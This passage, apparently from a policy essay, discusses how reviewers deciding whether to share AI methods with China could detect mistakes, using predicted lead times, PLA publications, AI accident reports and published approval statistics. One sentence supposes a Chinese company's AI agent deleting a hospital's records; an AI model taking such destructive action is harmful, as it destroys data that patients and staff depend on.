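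Reviewers can notice errors more easily if the record contains predictions. If they estimated that a method would give China a 12-month lead but an equivalent Chinese paper appears after three months, they overestimated T and should lower their estimates for similar work. They can also check PLA papers, patents and procurement notices for methods they decided to share. Journalists discovered in this way that Chinese military researchers had built on Meta's Llama model.

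The opposite mistake, withholding something useful, leaves less evidence. Reviewers could look for it by comparing reports of AI accidents with the methods they have withheld. If a Chinese company's agent deletes a hospital's records and an American method they had withheld would probably have stopped it, the reviewers should reconsider that decision and similar ones. Publishing yearly totals of approvals, refusals and delays would let outsiders see whether reviewers were becoming stricter.

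Reviewers will miss some errors. BIS made 1,840 checks on the users of American exports in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of them after shipment, but while inspectors can visit a machine in a factory, they cannot find every copy of a program. Because the PLA also keeps much of its work secret, reviewers who find no trace of a shared method in Chinese military publications should lower their estimate of military adoption only slightly.
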